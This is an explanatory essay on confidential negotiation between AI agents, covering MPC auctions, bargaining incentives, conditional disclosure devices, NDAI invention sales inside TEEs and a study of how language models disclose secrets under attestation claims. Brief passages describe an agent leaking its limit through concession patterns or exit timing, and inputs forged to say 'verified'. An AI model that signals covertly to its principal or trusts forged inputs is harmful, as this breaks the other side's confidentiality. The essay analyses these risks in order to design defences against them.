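ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* reports that the computation, on 14 January 2008, took about thirty minutes on three laptops. There were 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. About 80% of the farmers who answered a survey said it was important to them that their bids stayed confidential.

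The system assumed that all three operators would follow the protocol. Bogetoft and colleagues call this acceptable because none of the three seriously suspected the others of an attack, and each preferred not to be responsible for the data. Agents acting for two strangers could not make the same assumption. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2012) nevertheless lists negotiations among the technique's other possible uses.

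The auction also gave farmers little reason to bid falsely, because one farmer among 1,229 can hardly move the price. With only two parties, the incentive to bid falsely is unavoidable. When they trade at the price halfway between their bids, every pound the buyer takes off its bid lowers the price by 50p.

### The same incentives without the mediator

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen without a subsidy, even with a perfect mediator. In their model, both traders can report their valuations in confidence to a broker, who decides whether they trade and at what price. At best, MPC does exactly what this broker would do, so a buyer that could gain by lying to the broker can gain just as much by entering the same lie into the computation. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, note that no protocol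 can force a party to use its true input.

The broker's results also hold under encryption. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for players with limited computing power, every equilibrium of an abstract game has a counterpart in any cryptographic protocol that faithfully represents the game.

Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The circuit compares their bids and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. If both bid honestly, they trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*, and their combined gain averages 1/6. But a buyer with a value of 0.8 who expects the seller to bid honestly can raise its average gain from 0.16 to 0.213 by bidding 0.533 instead of 0.8. Sellers likewise have an incentive to exaggerate their costs.

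In the best equilibrium, each side allows for the other's exaggeration. The buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller bids 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The buyer's bid is the higher one only if

2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which means *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4

A buyer whose value is 0.8 then bids 0.617. It trades with a seller whose cost is 0.3 and who bids 0.45, but not with one whose cost is 0.6 and who bids 0.65.

To find the average gain, let *d* be *v* − *c*. Its probability density is 1 − *d* for positive values, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Honest bids would achieve 1/6, the same integral taken from 0 to 1. The traders miss the least valuable 44% of worthwhile trades and lose about 16% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game does better in this example, so a different circuit would not raise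 the average gain.

For the press, let 0 stand for £40,000 and 1 for £52,000, so that a sale requires the firm's limit to exceed the dealer's by at least £3,000. If the firm's limit is £50,000 and the dealer's is £44,000, the firm bids £47,667, the dealer bids £45,667, and they trade at £46,667. If the firm's limit is instead £46,000, it bids £45,000, which is below the dealer's bid, so there is no sale. The dealer lost this same sale by asking for £50,000 when neither side used cryptography.

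A subsidy could let both sides report honestly. The buyer would pay the seller's reported cost and the seller would receive the buyer's reported value, so neither report would affect its own sender's price. But an outsider would have to pay the difference, which averages 1/6 and equals the entire gain from trade. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, no smaller subsidy is enough.

The result assumes that every value in the range is possible. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 makes every worthwhile trade happen without a mediator or a circuit.

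MPC improves on a human mediator because it involves nobody like Böttiger who could be bribed or leak a sealed price. A firm also risks less by entering its limit. If no deal follows, the dealer hasn't seen the number and can't come back the next week with an offer of exactly that much. This may persuade some principals to negotiate who would otherwise stay away. However, a failed run often leaves a worthwhile trade undone, so both sides may want to try again, and bidders who expect a second run will bid less generously in the first.

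### When an issuer signs the inputs

The circuit can also check signatures. It could accept the seller's cost only if an auditor has signed it, without showing it to the buyer. The seller then can't exaggerate its cost, so its incentive constraint disappears.

| Inputs that an issuer has signed | Worthwhile trades made | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
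| The seller's cost, with the price equal to it | All | 0.167 | 0 |
| Both, with the price halfway | All | 0.083 | 0.083 |

A signed seller's cost makes efficient trade possible, but the whole gain has to go to the buyer, since a buyer with a high value would otherwise pretend to have a low one. A seller with a choice would therefore withhold its certificate. When the buyer's value is signed too, each side does better on average, but a buyer whose value is above about 0.85 gains more when neither side has a certificate and would prefer to hide its own.

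Outside parties can vouch for few of the inputs to a deal. An auditor can sign a statement of what it costs a manufacturer to build a press to order, but no outside party can vouch for what the press is worth to the printing firm buying it.

### Quitting after the answer

In the garbled circuit, the firm's agent opens the answer label first. If it dislikes the price, it can claim that the connection failed. If the firm sees £46,667 and knows how the dealer chooses its bids, it can work out that the dealer would accept £44,000. It can then abandon the run and offer that amount, saving up to £2,667.

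Sending the answer in small pieces does not fully solve the problem. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, studied two computers that want to agree on a random bit. If one quits partway, the other must still output a bit, so each keeps a default answer ready in every round. Before the first message, the two defaults are independent and match at most as often as the likelier bit comes up. By the end, they must almost always match. So in some round, one computer's default reflects information that the other's does not yet include. A cheating computer can quit in that round if it dislikes its own default.

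If two computers always agree after *r* rounds when both are honest, a cheating one can shift the probability of the other's result by at least 1/(8*r* + 2). That is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and 0.12 for a hundred. More rounds shrink the advantage, but no fixed number removes it. This limit applies directly to a circuit that picks a random price. Cryptographers have since found fair protocols for some other outputs, including which of two numbers from a short list is larger.

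A third server would get round the limit if both sides trusted it not to collude, because Cleve's result applies only when at least half of the participants may cheat. Two agents on their own can use deposits:

1. Before the run, each agent leaves £3,000 with an escrow service or in a program on a public ledger.
2. The firm's agent has until a deadline to publish the answer label. It can't invent a false one, because it has seen only the label that it opened.
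3. If it publishes nothing, its deposit goes to the dealer.
4. If there is a deal, each side gets its deposit back only when it completes the sale.

The firm's deposit has to exceed what it could gain by quitting, which is £2,667 here. A firm whose connection really failed would also lose its deposit, so the deadline should leave time to reconnect. The dealer should lose its deposit if the circuit is faulty, because the firm would then have nothing to publish.

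Making a party lose by quitting early is easier than making the result impossible to influence. *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues) calls the second requirement strong fairness and notes that two parties can't achieve it if one can stop early. In the original protocol for tossing a coin by telephone, a player who hangs up can change the result, but only to its own disadvantage. This weaker guarantee is usually good enough for agents that care about money.

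### Wanting to be the only one who knows

Halpern and Teague consider parties that want to learn the result but would also prefer that the others don't. Suppose three firms each hold one piece of a result, and all three pieces are needed to reveal it. The firms are supposed to announce their pieces at the same time. A firm that stays silent learns the result alone if the other two announce, and is no worse off otherwise. All three therefore stay silent, and nobody learns the result. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) describes this as a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

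Extra rounds don't help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send a piece in the last round, so nobody has a reason to send one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Halpern and Teague prove that this rules out any protocol with a known time limit, including the standard MPC protocols of the time.

One solution is to make the number of rounds random. In a simple version, each round has a 10% chance of containing the real result, and the parties learn whether it did only after the round ends. A party that holds back its piece has a 10% chance of learning the result alone and a 90% chance of exposing itself, after which the others stop. If the result is worth 10 to a party when everyone learns it and 15 when only that party does, cheating in the first round yields 1.5 on average, while honesty yields 10.

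The parties must send their messages simultaneously, because otherwise one can wait for the others' messages before sending its own. Halpern and Teague believe that rational parties can't compute a result together if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, as they can on the internet.

How much this matters depends on the result. If the firm and the dealer agree on a price, both have to know it before they can trade, so neither gains by keeping it secret. The three firms with repair costs are closer to Halpern and Teague's case, because Firm A could enter 50 instead of 20, subtract 30 from the announced total, and be the only one to know the true average.

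### Hidden limits and visible offers

Roy and Singh use cryptography for parts of a negotiation in which the agents still exchange offers openly. Their agents run on the users' devices, using a 500-million-parameter language model trained to imitate a larger one.

1. The devices attest to each other which program they are running, which takes 45 ms.
2. The agents privately check whether their price ranges overlap, and stop if they do not.
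3. They exchange offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it lies within the sender's hidden limits, which takes 80 ms to make.
4. When the offers are close enough, the agents settle on the average.

In simulated insurance and purchasing negotiations, with 150 trials per scenario, the agents reached an acceptable deal 87% of the time, after about six rounds. Removing the overlap check lowered the success rate by 8%. The check can't make an impossible deal possible, so it probably raises the success rate by excluding negotiations where no deal was possible from the count.

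The proofs add little evidence, because the principals chose the limits themselves and no issuer signed them. The overlap check also gives the parties a reason to enter false inputs. A dealer that would accept £44,000 can enter £49,000, and if the ranges still overlap, the dealer knows it can ask for £49,000.

Roy and Singh also admit that proofs can't stop an agent from revealing its limit through its behaviour, for example by making large concessions at first and smaller ones later. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) measured how much such patterns reveal. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which an agent used a fixed formula to raise its offers towards a secret budget between $2,000 and $8,000. Rani trained three machine-learning programs on the offers and the time between them, then used the programs to estimate the budgets in other negotiations. An estimate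 counted as correct if it was within about $300 of the budget. Always guessing the middle of the range would succeed 10% of the time.

Rani then added random noise to the offers, with the most noise in the early rounds, and capped each offer at the budget.

| Share of correct guesses | Neural network | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fixed concessions | 83.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
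| With randomised offers | 32.5% | 40.2% | 38.5% |

The noise lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4% and made negotiations about 43% longer. Rani reports that the noise did not hurt the agent's results, measured as the final price divided by the budget, but that ratio rose from 0.890 to 0.908, and a buyer would normally want it to fall.

The programs in the table had learned from agents that used no noise. A neural network that adapted to the noise did only slightly better, at 34.1%. All of them only watched, whereas a real counterparty could make offers designed to test the agent's limit or combine what it learned from several negotiations. The fixed formula may also make the task easier than it would be with real agents, because its last possible offer is the budget itself. However, the language models in Liu's tests often stated their limits outright.

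When two agents compute a deal in a single joint computation, neither can study the other's concessions. Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to show that a broker can reproduce the result of any haggling by asking both sides for their valuations, working out what each would have done, and announcing the outcome. An MPC circuit can do the same if the bidding strategies are simple formulas, but running a language model inside MPC would be far slower. With the circuit, the dealer would see a price or "no deal", but not the firm's successive offers of £40,000, £45,000 and £47,500.

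## Disclosure that takes effect only if there is a deal

A joint computation suits a deal that depends on two numbers, but sometimes one side has to see the evidence itself. For example, neither agent could write a program to judge the dealer's confidential letters about the press. The dealer can prove its claim by showing the firm the letters, but the firm then learns everything else in them too, and can't unlearn it if the talks fail.

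The dealer would be safer if the disclosure took effect only when the two sides reached a deal. That requires either a binding promise about how the firm will use what it learns, or a way to make the firm's agent forget it.

### A country with a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example from the theory of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. Inspectors could find out, but they would also learn which of two places is the army's weak point. Country 1 would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point but lose more from an attack on the other place, so it will not attack on a guess.

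Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. A strong country 2 wins 60% of the time and a weak one 30%, so war is worth 50 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. Country 1 can offer 50, which both types accept, or 20, which only the weak type accepts. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below 60%, it does better on average by offering 20, but a strong country 2 will then go to war.

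Letting the inspectors in would raise the offer to 50, which is no more than a strong country 2 expects from fighting. Country 1 would then also attack the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore refuses inspection, so refusing doesn't prove weakness and unraveling fails.

Both sides can do better if country 2 admits the inspectors only after country 1 has bound itself to offer 60 and leave the weak point alone. A strong country 2 then gets 60 instead of 50, and country 1 gets 40 instead of the 30 it expects from a war.

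*Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, points out that none of this would be necessary if country 2 could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. Strong countries would then prove their strength, which would set off unraveling. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove one fact about signed data without revealing another, but an inspector who counts tanks also sees where they are. The earlier version suggests that AI agents could face the same difficulty if proving something means sharing a neural network that has no cleanly separated parts.

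### Devices that disclose only to each other

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party submits a device, which is a binding set of instructions. One part of the device decides whether to reveal the party's type, and the other decides how to act. Both parts can depend on which device the other party submitted. With two parties, the equilibrium works like this:

1. The parties settle on a target outcome for every pair of types, and on a device that carries it out.
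2. If the other party has submitted the agreed device, each device reveals its owner's type.
3. Both devices now know both types and carry out the target outcome.
4. If the other party has submitted anything else, the device reveals nothing to it and takes the action that holds its payoff down the most.

Each device checks which device it faces, not what that device has decided, so neither has to wait for the other to go first.

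A folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove one for their model, in which the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan of action produces them. They are individually rational if every type expects at least as much as it could secure against others who tried to hold its payoff down and kept their own types secret. In a sale, the worst the other side can usually do is refuse to trade, so no type should expect to lose by taking part.

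These conditions do not include the incentive constraint, which an earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for devices that cannot disclose anything, had to include. A weak country 2 would still like to pass for a strong one and collect 60, but country 1's device responds to the army the inspectors found. If outsiders could verify the limits of the printing firm and the dealer, their devices could make every worthwhile sale happen, as a joint computation can when an issuer has signed both inputs.

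That result depends on types being verifiable, which in the model means that a party can stay silent but cannot disclose a type other than its own. The devices make hard evidence safer to use, but they don't create it. Nobody can verify what the press is worth to the firm, so the theorem does not solve the agents' disagreement over price. It applies much better to an army, a document or a piece of software.

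The theorem also does not determine the target price. With limits of £50,000 and £44,000, target prices of £44,100 and £49,900 are both equilibria. The agents would have to agree on a rule for the price before either knew the other's limit, and a firm that expects a high limit would argue for a different rule from one that expects a low limit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that today's human institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and the ability to commit that the model requires. They present the model as an ideal to measure real agents against.

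### Programs that simulate each other

A device that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is fragile. If two companies wrote programs that behave identically but differ by one character, the programs would punish each other.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's alternative builds on a program by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how its counterpart would play against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations cooperates by chance and all the earlier ones copy it. With ε at 5%, this takes 20 layers of simulation on average.

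In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, cooperating means revealing one's type and playing one's part in the target outcome. The program normally reveals its type only if its simulations show that the other program reveals too and acts as agreed. With probability ε it reveals regardless, which a cheat can exploit. A cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 1%.

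Each side also has to show that the published code really controls its agent, which it can do with remote attestation. A harder problem is that an agent's code may reveal its private information to anyone who reads it, before any condition has taken effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private data in separate modules. Alternatively, each agent could send a copy of itself into a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only the devices' decisions. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

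*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible implementations. DiGiovanni and Clifton partly agree. They doubt that independently trained neural networks will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

### An invention inside a TEE

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a box of this kind for selling inventions. The name combines "AI" with "NDA", the non-disclosure agreement that companies sign before they share secrets. NDAs are hard to enforce because the inventor has to discover that the other side used the idea and then prove it in court.

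Suppose the printing firm has invented a faster way to dry ink and offers it to a press manufacturer. With the manufacturer's investment, the process is worth £100,000. The firm could earn a fraction *a* of that value alone, here 40%, or £40,000. The manufacturer won't pay for a process it hasn't seen, but once it has seen the process, it can use it without paying. So the firm shows nothing and earns its £40,000 alone, and the two sides miss out on a joint gain of £60,000. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

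Under an NDAI agreement, two AI agents inspect the invention inside a TEE:

1. Both companies agree to use the program. The firm gives its agent the invention, and the manufacturer gives its agent a budget.
2. The firm's agent shows the whole invention to the manufacturer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the manufacturer and the payment to the firm.
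4. If either agent exits or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents divide the joint gain equally. The firm's share of the total value is then

*a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2

which is 70% in the example. The firm gets £70,000 and the manufacturer keeps £30,000, so each is £30,000 better off than without the program.

The manufacturer's agent reads the process itself, so the firm cannot pass off a poor process as a good one. For this part of the firm's type, the program meets DiGiovanni and Clifton's premise. The program does not verify *a*, which the model treats as common knowledge, so a firm that persuaded the other agent it could earn £60,000 alone would raise the price to £80,000. The model also gives the invention a single value that both agents recognise on sight. In practice, the manufacturer may have private plans that make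 the process worth more to it, and its agent has no reason to mention them.

The manufacturer could also push the price down by limiting its agent's budget. If the agent has only £45,000, the firm still gains £5,000 by accepting. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the firm's agent could then reveal less of the invention, and that a manufacturer who sets a low budget loses every seller whose alternative is worth more than that budget.

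A budget also limits the damage from an agent's mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues add a random error to the price the buyer's agent offers. The seller's agent rejects every offer below the agreed share, so half of all deals fail. If the best possible invention is worth 1 and the seller's share is 60%, the buyer still gains on average as long as the errors stay within ±0.4, or within ±0.6 if its agent's budget is capped at the highest price the agent should ever pay. The firm's agent could save many of the failed deals by accepting slightly low offers, since anything above £40,000 beats its alternative.

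### Why not prove the invention's properties?

The firm could instead use zero-knowledge proofs to show that its process has certain properties. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer doesn't always know what to ask. In their example, a buyer mistakes an elephant for a forklift after receiving proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel. Every statement was true, but the buyer hadn't thought to ask how much water the product drinks. An agent that sees the whole product can work out which questions matter.

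The proven statement may itself be valuable to others. During the Second World War, proof that somebody had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes, even without details of how it was done. If the firm proves that ink can dry in two seconds, the manufacturer's engineers may stop doubting that it is possible and find their own method.

MPC could in principle run the same inspection without trusted hardware, but a language model would run far more slowly that way. Indistinguishability obfuscation would scramble a program so that people could run it without learning the secrets inside, but Stephenson and colleagues consider it still mostly theoretical.

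### How valuable a secret can be

The inspection is only as safe as the hardware, and a valuable enough invention makes an attack worthwhile. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among TEEs from several providers, so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it and fewer learn nothing. Let *p* be the chance of detecting any one breach, and let *C* be the penalty for each provider if the group is caught. A group of *k* providers escapes with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and each then receives an equal part of the secret's value ω. Colluding does not pay if

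(1 − *p*)^*k* · ω/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) · *C*

The largest value that the scheme can protect is therefore

Φ = *k* (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) *C* / (1 − *p*)^*k*

The condition in the paper's main text uses *p*^*k*, the chance of detecting every breach, but this bound requires the chance of detecting at least one.

With *k* = 3, *p* = 0.1 and *C* = $1 million, the group escapes 72.9% of the time. The bound is 3 × 0.271 ÷ 0.729 × $1 million, or about $1.1 million. It falls quickly when breaches are harder to detect:

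| Providers needed to rebuild the secret | Φ if *p* = 10% | Φ if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $111,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $469,000 | $41,000 |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $92,000 |
| 5 | $3.5 million | $258,000 |

In the model, a seller whose invention is worth more than Φ reveals only a part worth Φ. That may be possible for a collection of designs, but half a chemical formula could be worthless.

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that if three of five providers colluded, they could not profit from stealing a secret worth less than about $1 billion. They assume that a single breach has a 0.5% chance of being detected and that larger conspiracies are easier to detect, which raises the chance of catching three providers to 4.4%. The assumed penalty is the loss of a provider's whole TEE business, which they value at $7.5 billion. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

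Both numbers look optimistic. The 0.5% is a guess, and reading a secret with a stolen attestation key may leave no trace. If the thieves are three bribed technicians who would each lose $1 million, the same formula gives protection for only $138,000. The same attack may work on all three machines, in which case the thefts are hardly independent. Because a successful break-in can expose every invention on the machines, ω should be the total value of the secrets they hold, not the value of one.

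Splitting the secret may not even protect it during the inspection. If a language model reads the invention inside one TEE, that machine holds the complete text, so the first row of the table applies. To keep the secret split throughout, the machines would have to run the model in MPC.

### Agents that can forget

Game theory normally assumes perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have done and seen. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) ask what changes when a player can forget and others can see that it has. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but not the memory of taking it. Formally, the pill merges situations that the player could previously tell apart, so the player must act the same way in all of them.

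In one example, a spy offers the KGB a list of names. The KGB pays through an intermediary, checks the list, and gets its money back only if it takes the pill. The KGB can also make the spy take the pill after a sale, so he can't sell the list again. An NDAI agreement has an equivalent only for the buyer's pill. The seller, here the printing firm, keeps its own copy of the drying process, and a TEE can't stop it from offering the process to a second manufacturer.

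The pill would also solve the problem of the weak point. Schlegel and Sun describe generals who inspect each other's bases, negotiate, and then forget what they saw. Human inspectors can't forget on demand, but a program could analyse sensor data in a TEE and report only the army's strength, as long as both countries trusted the sensors.

Forgetting can replace a strategic commitment. Suppose a seller with no costs meets the same customer on two days. The customer's valuation is the same on both days and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A seller that remembers a sale will charge more the next day, so the customer is less willing to buy on the first day, to hide their valuation.

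| | Seller remembers | Seller forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Price on day 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Price on day 2 | 0.60 after a sale, 0.30 after a refusal | 0.50 |
| Seller's average revenue | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Customer's average gain | 0.325 | 0.25 |

The seller earns more by forgetting, but the customer loses more than the seller gains. Forgetting can be a bargaining tactic as well as a courtesy to the other side. Schlegel and Sun also describe a buyer who haggles over a carpet and keeps forgetting how long the talks have lasted. The vendor cannot wear the buyer down, so in one equilibrium the vendor gives in.

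For the press, a program in a TEE could compare the two sides' prices and, if they don't allow a deal, release only "no sale" and erase the firm's limit. Like MPC, this would stop the dealer from later making an offer at exactly that limit.

Deletion is usually hard to prove because someone may have made a copy earlier. A TEE avoids this problem if the seller checks the attestation quote before sending the program anything. The quote shows that the program on the buyer's side cannot release the secret without a deal, so the seller needs no further proof when the session ends. The host may have recorded the encrypted messages that carried the secret, so the program must also erase the keys that could decrypt them.

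Even a "no deal" result can leak information through its timing. If the manufacturer's agent chooses when to exit, it could exit after 11 minutes to tell its principal that the process needs 11% of some ingredient. The program should therefore report every failure at the same fixed time.

### How language models judge their surroundings

An NDAI agreement works only if the seller's agent discloses the invention when it is safe to do so. A language model cannot sense what machine it is running on, so it has to rely on the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, became interested in this problem after a trial with Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. They had expected language models to form more alliances when negotiating under NDAI rules, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages.

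In their main experiment, published in March 2026, a language model acted for an inventor. A buyer's agent asked for the full technical details of the invention, and the model wrote one reply. Its prompt explained the NDAI proposal and told it to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. There were four versions:

- The prompt says that the model is not in a TEE and that its messages may leak.
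- The prompt says that the model is in a TEE.
- The prompt says the same, and the model must run an attestation check, which passes.
- The prompt says the same, but the check fails.

Bottazzi and Park tested ten models on ten inventions, with five runs of each combination, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another language model compared each reply with the secret details and scored it from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

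| Model | Told "no TEE" | Told "TEE" | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
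| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

On average, an unsupported claim that the model was in a TEE raised disclosure by 0.142, and a passing check added only 0.023 more. Seven models disclosed more after a passing check than after the claim alone, and three disclosed less. A failed check lowered disclosure in every model. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

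The first half of that conclusion is a little generous. GPT-5.2 still disclosed 44% of the details after a failed check, and GPT-4o disclosed 63% when the prompt said that messages might leak. The second half may be too harsh, because the passing check gave the model good news but also made it call a tool and think about security. At least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then disclosed nothing, which could be a reaction to the extra task. The last two versions differ only in the result of the check, and every model disclosed more when the check passed.

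If these scores stood for the share of the drying process's value that the agent revealed, an average agent with a passing check would earn the firm only about £14,000 of the £30,000 it could gain. An average agent that knew it had no TEE would give away details that the firm could have used on its own to earn about £12,000.

The test had other limits. The models ran on ordinary machines with simulated attestation results, and a single reply may not show how much an agent would reveal in a longer negotiation. Repeating the test in a real NDAI program would be hard because the program is designed to hide the agent's replies from outsiders. Newer models may respond differently.

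A better-calibrated model would still have trouble judging from a tool's reply whether it is on a verified machine, because whoever controls its inputs can make the reply say "verified". The firm's own software should therefore check the attestation quote and send the agent the invention only if the quote is valid. The agent would then never hold the invention on an unverified machine, and its prompt could tell it to disclose freely. Bottazzi and Park did not test such an instruction.
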